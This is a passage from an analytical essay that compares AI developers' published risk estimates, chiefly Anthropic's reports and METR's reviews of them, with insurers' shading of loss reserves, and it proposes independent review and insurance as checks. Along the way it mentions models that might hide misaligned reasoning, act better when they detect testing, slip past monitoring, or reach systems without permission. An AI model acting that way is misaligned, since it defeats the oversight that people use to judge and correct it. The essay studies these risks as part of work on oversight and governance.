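| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, treats such judgements as factors to multiply, so the result depends heavily on how readers interpret the words. In the second row, if "very unlikely" means 1 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance that this misalignment exists and safeguards fail to contain it is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4 percent. If the same words mean 5 percent and 55 percent, the chance is 0.05 × 0.45, or 2.25 percent. Two readers could accept everything Anthropic wrote and still disagree about the risk by a factor of more than five.

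### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

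A framework describes a method, so publishing one doesn't show that the resulting estimate is right. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer with a very uncertain estimate therefore has considerable freedom in describing it. Until the Illinois audits begin, outside review depends mostly on what developers agree to.

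### Agreeing with the estimate but not the argument

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. It agreed with the overall estimate in each of the five reviews below.

| Review | Risk and models | Anthropic's estimate | METR's view of the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Mostly adequate |
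| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Several weak subclaims |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low | Inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, models up to July 2026 | Low | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence |
| November 2026 | Automated research, models of 15 July 2026 | Low | Warning threshold plausibly already crossed |

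#### October 2025 and March 2026

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a critique by its own stress-testing team and sample data from its tests. Key employees answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the conclusion depended on.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which were small and mostly concerned how the company trains its models. METR judged them justified on balance, because the redacted details would plausibly have helped competitors.

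METR's review led to changes in the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

METR's main remaining doubt was about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. A model might have misaligned reasoning so simple that it never needs to write it down. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, but that argument gets weaker as models improve.

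In March METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on a stronger model, Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with Anthropic's estimate but worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better than usual. METR had also noticed some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

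Public use is good evidence about a model's abilities, since someone would probably notice if it could do the work of a whole laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. A model with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, spread evenly over that year, would still have about a 98 percent chance of going ten weeks without causing one.

#### May 2026

Anthropic's assessment of whether Opus 4.6 could automate research relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for its models. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.

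METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with this evidence:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 percent and one who thought it was 49 percent would have given the same answer.
- Five employees first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic went back to these five to clarify what they meant, but not to the others.
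- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Employees may be poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR had become sceptical of such judgements after running randomised trials on software developers.

The selective follow-up would bias the result even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose each employee has a 20 percent chance of giving a different answer when asked again. Asking only the five who answered "likely" would change one answer to "unlikely" on average. Asking the other eleven as well would also change about two answers from "unlikely" to "likely". METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

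One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its review of the original version, but dropped the issue from a second version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. AI could accelerate progress enormously without full automation, for example by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

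METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR agreed because its own tests and months of public use gave no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Most of the survey's flaws would have made the models look less capable. Careless design could cause this without any intent to mislead, but random mistakes would be less likely to skew the results in the same direction.

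#### October 2026

For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less material, using only the internal version of the August report. As before, Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

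Model 2 was harder to assess because only Anthropic's staff can use it. METR had relied on public use to support its conclusions about Opus 4.6, and Model 2 has no such record.

### The factor of two

The clearest difference between a public and a private estimate concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026 as two conditions:

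1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. Automation by AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The threshold is an early warning, so a developer can cross it while the immediate risk of catastrophe is still low.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

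METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A rough calculation supports METR's point. METR later estimated the speed-up on benchmarks at 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 was about as uncertain, the chance that the true figure exceeded two was around 45 percent. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance, but a reader of the public sentence would hardly have guessed that the question was so close.

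In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by then.

#### How METR measured the speed-up

For this review and a companion study, METR had its closest access yet to Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

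Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Different methods of analysing the benchmark data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but it called this estimate substantially uncertain.

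The result also depends on the starting period. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier rate was 15 percent higher than the one METR used, a factor of 2 becomes about 1.7, and Anthropic would still be below its threshold.

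Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also offers a way to check whether the factor of two is believable. Suppose research progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

> speed of research progress = √(labour × computing power)

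AI improves through more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times faster for overall progress to double. With the same computing power for experiments, labour would then have to become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to perhaps ten times, because researchers use up the easier ideas first. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The figures roughly agree, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence, and the calculation depends on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally.

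Outsiders cannot check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. METR could say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence but could not show the evidence itself.

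The pilot's redactions had been small. By November, readers had to take far more on trust from a reviewer that needs Anthropic's permission to see the company's data. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Halfway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

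#### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic published other figures between August and November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives two from system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models.

| Document | Speed-up or position on the threshold |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Not yet a factor of 2 |
| August risk report, private version | Just below 2, plausibly above it |
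| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, late September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | About 1.9 on benchmarks |
| Anthropic's share prospectus, early November | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| System card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| Amended prospectus, 10 November | Anthropic has met it |

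The figures in the two system cards were lower than the private estimate from August, but not necessarily false. "At least 1.5" is true if the real figure is 2, and the documents may not have measured exactly the same thing. Mowshowitz attributes the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 to newer internal models that METR included in its analysis. Still, anyone who followed only the public figures would have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold than the company believed.

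In the amended prospectus, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace of improvement and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had seen current models do. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that this can be consistent with the previous day's system card, because the card was about a single model, while the prospectus was about where the company's research was heading.

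However, the threshold already counted expectations in August. "Not yet" describes only the speed-up at the time, not whether Anthropic expected to reach two. With an estimate just below two and rapidly improving models, Anthropic had good reason to consider that possibility.

### Shading or honest uncertainty

On a suspicious reading, Anthropic shaded its public report because it was close to a limit, as some insurers appear to do. Its private estimate was just below two, and it publicly disclosed which side of the limit the estimate was on but not how close it was. Commercial secrecy does not explain this wording, because "roughly two" would have helped competitors little more than "not yet by a factor of 2".

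Anthropic had also changed some of its limits. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. It may have had good reasons for the change, since a threshold that covers any significant help may not separate ordinary models from truly dangerous ones, but an insurer can't change its own capital requirement when it gets close to it.

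The other reading is that Anthropic had a very uncertain estimate, let outsiders examine it, and revised its position within three months. It gave METR the private wording that METR used to criticise the public wording, and let METR publish both that criticism and the fact that most of the key evidence was missing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check.

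Outsiders had also expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. These forecasters had no threshold to stay below, so a low estimate alone does not show shading.

Anthropic's broader disclosures also support the second reading. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to publish, but he criticises the changed thresholds and says some of the company's concessions do not affect its conclusions.

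The evidence of shading is stronger for the public wording than for the estimate behind it. The private report included the central figure, the likely direction of error and the chance that Anthropic was already over the limit, as a candid estimate should. The public sentence gave readers a more reassuring impression. It is unknown whether anyone intended this, and a single estimate near a limit can't establish a pattern. Researchers looking for a pattern among insurers needed thousands of filings.

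What prompted the announcement in November is also unclear. It came five days after METR published its findings, which suggests that outside review may have helped prompt it. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus. New results from its own models could also have changed the company's mind.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The trust had not asked for one when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

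### What other developers publish

Other large developers publish safety frameworks and documents about individual models, but these mostly cover what a model can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses its own "critical capability levels". Anthropic's "low" is instead an estimate of the risk that remains after allowing for the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards.

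Even judgements about the same danger are hard to compare, because each company chooses its own tests and thresholds. If two companies' models help equally with weapons research, one company might report that the help is significant and that its model has crossed its threshold, while the other reports that its model has not. Anthropic's reports are not fully comparable with each other either, because it changed two thresholds between February and August.

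When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist of assumptions like the one in the Anthropic pilot. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made the evaluators more confident that their measurements were not misleading. METR also lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments.

These exercises are much less useful for judging how companies describe their own estimates. METR could criticise "not yet by a factor of 2" because Anthropic had published the sentence and shared the private version. A developer that reports only that its model is below a threshold gives reviewers less to criticise, so the number of published criticisms is a poor guide to which company's estimates are worst.

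The nearest thing to a common assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It used the same four-week period for all four companies to examine the risk that AI agents inside them could start operating without permission. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. But the estimates are METR's, so they can't show whether one company understates its own risk more than another.

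## What the insurance evidence predicts for AI developers

Outside reviewers have examined only a handful of AI developers' risk estimates, nearly all from one company, which is too few to reveal a general bias. Research on insurers suggests where to look for one, if developers' risk estimates are similar enough to insurers' loss reserves.

### How the two settings compare

| Feature | Insurer's loss reserve | AI developer's estimate of catastrophic risk |
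|---|---|---|
| Who estimates | Management, with advice from an actuary | The developer's own staff and management |
| Gain from a low figure | Higher profit and surplus, better ratings, bonuses | Fewer delays and safeguards, less worried customers and regulators |
| Gain from a high figure | Deferred tax, a case for higher prices | Protection from investors' lawsuits, perhaps support for rules that burden rivals |
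| Defensible range | 15 percent either side of the actuary's figure in the NAIC's example | Readers of the same words can differ by a factor of five |
| Limits | Regulators set them, and crossing one can bring scrutiny or loss of control | Developers mostly set their own and can change them |
| Who reviews, with what data | Actuary, auditor and state examiner, who can see the claims records | Reviewers the developer lets in, who see what it shares |
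| When the truth appears | Usually within years, across thousands of filings | Within months for some forerunners of harm, perhaps never for the catastrophe |

In the simple model of shading, the understatement is Bσ/c, where B is the reward for each unit of understatement, σ is the width of the defensible range and c is the penalty. The defensible range is much wider for AI developers than for insurers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and new safety practices that may undermine established ways of managing risk. If the range were four times as wide and the penalty half as large, the same reward would produce eight times the understatement.

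The reward for understating risk is harder to compare. Every dollar an insurer takes off its reserve adds a dollar to profit, but a developer may gain little from reporting a risk as 1 percent instead of 2 percent, unless a threshold lies between the two and the lower figure saves it months of delay.

The biggest difference between insurers and AI developers is how soon their estimates can be checked. Most insurance claims settle within ten years, but ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about a developer's estimate. If a developer put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.2 percent when it was really 1 percent, ten years without one would have a 98 percent chance under the first figure and a 90 percent chance under the second. A reader who started out thinking the two figures equally likely would still give the higher one a 48 percent chance of being right after those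 ten years.

### Five predictions

The table grades how well the evidence from insurers supports each prediction, and how well that evidence should carry over to AI.

| Prediction | Insurance evidence | Transfer to AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates settle just inside limits | Moderate | Moderate | Developers report crossing costly thresholds as readily as harmless ones |
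| Understatement grows with uncertainty and commercial pressure | Strong for pressure, moderate for uncertainty | Moderate | Developers' estimates fall no further below reviewers' where evidence is thin or competition is fierce |
| Shading stays within the range experts would accept | Moderate | Strong | Reviewers with full access often reject the headline estimate itself |
| General auditors add little without specialist knowledge and full data | Moderate | Strong | General audits lead to corrections as large as those from specialist reviews |
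| Developers overstate risk where alarm pays | Moderate | Weak | A developer gives investors, lawmakers and customers the same estimate |

#### Limits and pressure

The evidence that insurers set reserves to meet regulatory limits is mixed. Gaver and Paterson found weak insurers passing the regulators' screen, but honest errors could explain many of these cases, and *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error* disputes that passing was the motive. Under-reserving by commercial insurers rated below A- is better evidence that limits matter.

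Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide a more direct measurement. Factories there normally hired and paid private auditors to check their emissions. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had independent technicians take the same readings at the same places. Under the normal arrangement, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it.

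Anthropic's private estimate of a speed-up just below two fits this prediction, but one estimate near a limit could easily be a coincidence. Developers near a limit also have alternatives to shading their estimates, as insurers do. Gaver and Paterson (1999), in *Managing Insurance Company Financial Statements to Meet Regulatory and Tax Reporting Goals*, note that insurers can improve their IRIS ratios by selling investments at a gain, issuing shares or cutting dividends. A developer can go further and rewrite the threshold or replace the test. Researchers should therefore record every change to the threshold or test alongside the estimates, or they will conclude that the risk stayed low when in fact the limit moved.

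The effect of pressure has stronger support, because studies in several countries found more under-reserving at weak insurers. The effect of uncertainty is harder to isolate in insurers' filings, but German banks offer a good test. From 2007, large banks could calculate their required capital from their own estimates of each borrower's chance of default. They moved their loans to this system in stages, so two banks could lend to the same firm while only one bank's capital requirement for the loan depended on its own estimate.

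*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared banks' risk estimates for the same firm in the same year. Estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. They were lower still at banks short of capital, and the mismatch between capital requirements and actual losses was worse where the rules gave banks more discretion. Discretion differs from uncertainty, but both widen the range of figures a bank can defend.

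Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI developers face both a race for market share in which their survival is at stake and the overconfidence typical of young industries. Optimistic founders would keep a developer's risk estimates too low all the time, whereas competition should lower them most when a rival is about to release a model. Comparing one developer's estimates over time could help distinguish the two causes. Changes around share sales would be a poor test, because selling shares also raises the risk of a lawsuit.

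#### What experts and auditors could miss

The third prediction relies heavily on cases such as AmTrust, where the finance chief kept the total reserve inside the actuary's range. It should apply even more to AI because the range of estimates experts would accept is so wide. If they would accept any figure from 0.2 to 5 percent for some risk, a developer that privately believes the risk is 2 percent could publish 0.3 percent without any reviewer calling it unreasonable. METR's agreement with Anthropic's estimates is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic did not skew them.

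An estimate can also become biased while the method stays the same. German supervisors had approved the banks' models, and Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks lowered an existing borrower's estimate when the loan moved to the new system. But in 2009, the estimates fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Banks were apparently lending more to borrowers whose risk the models underrated. An AI developer could have a similar problem without changing any test if its training improved models' test results more than their safety.

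Studies linked large auditors to better reserves only when the auditors worked with specialist actuaries. The fraud at Independent Insurance shows that even specialists can fail if they don't have all the data. Auditors of AI developers are likely to have more trouble getting both specialist help and complete data. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) says that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the developers, and *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

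The Illinois audits, which start in 2028, could test this prediction if some developers hire general audit firms and others hire specialists. More careful developers might choose specialists, so following a developer that switches from one kind to the other would be more informative.

#### When alarm pays

Insurers have a clear reason to over-reserve when it reduces their tax, and Bradford and Logue could calculate the exact gain. An AI developer's reasons to exaggerate risk are less clear. A warning in a share prospectus gives some protection against lawsuits, and fear of AI can make a product look powerful or build support for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

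These rewards encourage developers to sound alarmed about AI in general, or about future models, while reassuring readers about the model now on sale. But an honest developer could believe both, since future models will be more capable. A fair test would compare what a developer tells different readers about the same model over the same period. Anthropic's system card and prospectus of November 2026 can't be used for this test because they covered different things.

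### Objections to the comparison

#### Staff would share the catastrophe

An insurance executive who underestimates claims could lose money and a career, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the developer's own staff. The staff therefore have a strong reason to estimate the risk carefully, but less reason to publish the estimate, because they can take precautions while the public report remains reassuring.

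Even the risk of their own death may not outweigh what employees stand to gain from a release. An employee's shares might gain $1 million from a release that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a fatal catastrophe. If the employee would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, the gain would still far outweigh the personal risk. Most people also care about the others who would die, which gives them a stronger reason to hold back. But an employee who expects a rival to release a similar model anyway may think that holding back would save nobody.

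Personal danger also doesn't prevent wishful thinking. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how Japan governed nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The research found a pattern of "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'", even though plant workers are among the first in danger from a meltdown. The danger to an AI developer's own staff is a good reason to doubt that they would knowingly hide a large risk, but a weak reason to rule out motivated reasoning.

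#### No money is at stake in the accounts

The insurance evidence applies to a developer's risk estimates when they could delay a release or require expensive safeguards, even though calling a risk "low" doesn't change reported profit as a loss reserve does. Pollution readings don't change reported profit either, but auditors in Gujarat still understated pollution because the factories that hired them could face penalties. The insurance evidence doesn't apply to estimates that have no consequences. In Germany, banks' estimates showed no such downward bias for loans whose capital requirements did not depend on those estimates.

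#### The evidence comes from one regulated industry

The studies of German banks and Indian pollution auditors largely answer this objection. The bias in Germany was also large. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for the affected loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

The German banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew of the extra risk. Researchers could look for similar clues at AI developers. If a company publicly calls a model's risk low but restricts its own employees' access to it, or asks for unusually broad insurance, its private estimate may be higher than its public one. These clues are ambiguous, since a company might restrict access only to protect trade secrets.

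The objection is partly right. Insurers, banks and factories all face regulators who set limits and can impose penalties. AI developers face fewer external limits, which removes some reasons to skew their risk estimates, but they also face fewer checks.

#### A rare event gives no error to measure

This objection stands, because researchers can't calculate an average error for catastrophes that have not happened. An even more basic difficulty, according to *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), is that nobody can list all the catastrophes to which a developer should assign a probability.

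A partial answer is to have several groups estimate the losses from the same hypothetical disaster. The US government already does this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed AI scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) argues that the federal government should run such an exercise for the most severe AI risks.

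If developers answered the same questions as people with nothing to gain, researchers could check whether the developers' estimates were lower. This would resemble the comparison of two German banks lending to the same firm. It could show whether the two groups' estimates differed, but not which group was right.

The other partial reply is to measure errors in estimates of smaller events. A developer that repeatedly underestimates its security incidents may also underestimate larger dangers, although the two kinds of estimate use different evidence.

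### A public record of past estimates

Developers could publish an equivalent of Schedule P for a precursor of catastrophe that happens often enough to tally. One candidate is an AI model gaining access to a system without permission. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face revealed the same failures of safeguards and containment that the worst scenarios would involve.

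A developer may discover such incidents months later, when it examines old logs. Its first figure should therefore include an allowance for incidents that nobody has found yet, as an insurer's IBNR reserve does for claims. Every six months it would publish a new estimate for each earlier period:

| When the incidents happened | Estimate at end of period | 6 months later | 12 months later | 18 months later |
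|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2027 | 40 | 52 | 61 | 64 |
| July–December 2027 | 55 | 70 | 80 | |
| January–June 2028 | 60 | 75 | | |
| July–December 2028 | 70 | | | |

*Invented figures for one developer's total number of incidents, including those not yet found.*

Every estimate in this example rises, and readers can use the chain-ladder method to project the latest one. The estimates for the first three periods rose from a total of 155 to 197 in their first six months, a factor of 1.27. The next two factors are 1.16 and 1.05. If the pattern continues, the estimate for late 2028 will grow from 70 to 70 × 1.27 × 1.16 × 1.05, or about 108.

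Repeated increases would show that the developer was leaving information out of its first estimates, but not whether it did so deliberately. They could also come from better detection. A developer that searched twice as many logs would probably find more incidents and look worse than a careless rival, so the table would need to report how much each company had searched. A developer that changed its definition of an incident would have to restate the old rows, because otherwise a narrower definition would look like an improvement.

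Developers could also overstate the first estimate so that later revisions look favourable, as over-reserving insurers do. Overstating a forerunner of harm may be less dangerous than understating it, but it would make the record a worse guide to real changes in risk.

Five developers that each reported ten measures twice a year would produce 100 new estimates annually. That is far fewer than insurers provide, and many of the errors would share causes. Still, researchers would have enough data to start comparing developers within the same period, as they do with insurers.

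### Written reasons for changing the staff's figure

The records that AmTrust lacked would also be useful at AI developers. A developer could record its technical staff's estimate before management edits it. If management then published a different figure, it would have to record the size of the change and the reason for it. Kierans and colleagues similarly recommend that developers document decisions about risk trade-offs and the reasons behind them.

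This would give reviewers both the private and the public estimate, and a reason they could check later. For example, if management halved a risk estimate because it expected a new monitoring system to catch most attacks, a reviewer could test six months later whether the system did.

Managers could respond by pressuring staff before they record a figure, as insurers can with their actuaries. Staff may also own shares, and company lawyers may discourage them from recording alarming numbers that could later appear in court. The record would work better if several people gave separate estimates first, and if the law protected staff who recorded a high one. Despite these weaknesses, it is probably the cheapest of the remedies.

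### Reviewers the developer does not choose

Under most current proposals, AI developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Weil gives the example of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, which would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed verifiers. He compares the resulting conflict of interest to that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities could shop for a favourable rating.

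Licensing alone may not solve this problem. Gujarat's auditors needed certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Factories still paid so little that the fee often didn't cover the cost of taking the readings, which suggests some auditors never took them.

Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement at 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half:

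- they assigned auditors at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the work;
- independent technicians rechecked a random 20 percent of readings without warning;
- from the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. The same auditors reported more truthfully at these factories than at the others, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories then reduced their pollution, especially those that had polluted most.

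Because the experiment made all its changes at once, it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The rechecks may have been essential, and there is no equivalent way to recheck an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe. But a second team could repeat a random fifth of a reviewer's tests of a model's abilities, or search the same logs for incidents the reviewer missed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators and protect their independence. Under central funding, developers would no longer pay evaluators directly, but evaluators could still have other reasons to please them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, for independence rules that overlook pending job offers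 and cannot stop reviewers from worrying about future access.

A clearinghouse would therefore need the power to guarantee reviewers access as well as to assign them. Otherwise a developer could still show very little to a reviewer it didn't want. The small number of qualified people is another obstacle. If only three teams can do the work, each will soon review the same developer again, and the developer may hire some of their members.

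### Insurers' own capital behind the estimate

Weil would require AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk would lose money if it underpriced the policy. Fire insurers had a similar stake when they backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894. An AI insurer could hire the same specialists a licensed verifier would, monitor the developer throughout the policy, and charge more when a model was hard to evaluate.

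This would work best for harms that an insurer can afford to pay for. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose an AI disaster of that size has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year and the developer has $2 billion of cover:

| | Society | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $16 trillion | $2 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $16 billion | $2 million |
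| Yearly saving from halving the risk | $8 billion | $1 million |

The insurer would have little reason to spend more than $1 million a year to halve a risk that costs society $16 billion a year. Weil acknowledges that premiums are unlikely to reflect such extreme risks. He argues that many precautions against smaller harms, such as better security and monitoring, would also reduce the larger ones. He would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

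Weil wants courts to respond to near misses with punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe a developer nearly caused. If a near miss had a one-in-ten chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the damages might be around $10 billion. But a court would have to estimate that probability, which brings back the original problem. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, and a public record of incidents depends on developers reporting them.

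Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, is more specific about how a requirement could fail. A large developer might buy cover from a captive, an insurance company it owns, which would leave the same people judging the risk. Competing insurers might underprice policies to win customers in a new market. If the required cover went much above $500 million, insurers might refuse to offer it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that some insurers are already moving away from AI risks.

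Trout would ban captives, require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and encourage them to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could force existing insurers to create a joint pool. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) develops the idea of a mutual, in which developers would review one another's incidents. Each would have money at stake in its rivals' safety, but they would also share an interest in low premiums and lenient standards.

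Investors could provide the capital instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds on which developers would pay more interest if an independent index rated their safety practices as weaker. Developers would then have a reason to game the index, and whoever calculated it would need protection from the same pressures as any other reviewer.

In Trout's case studies, insurers priced unusual risks fairly well when they had thought about them, as with nuclear accidents. They did badly with risks they had overlooked, including terrorism before 2001 and business losses from pandemic lockdowns. This strengthens the case for combining insurance with scenario exercises, which force insurers to consider a danger before it causes losses.

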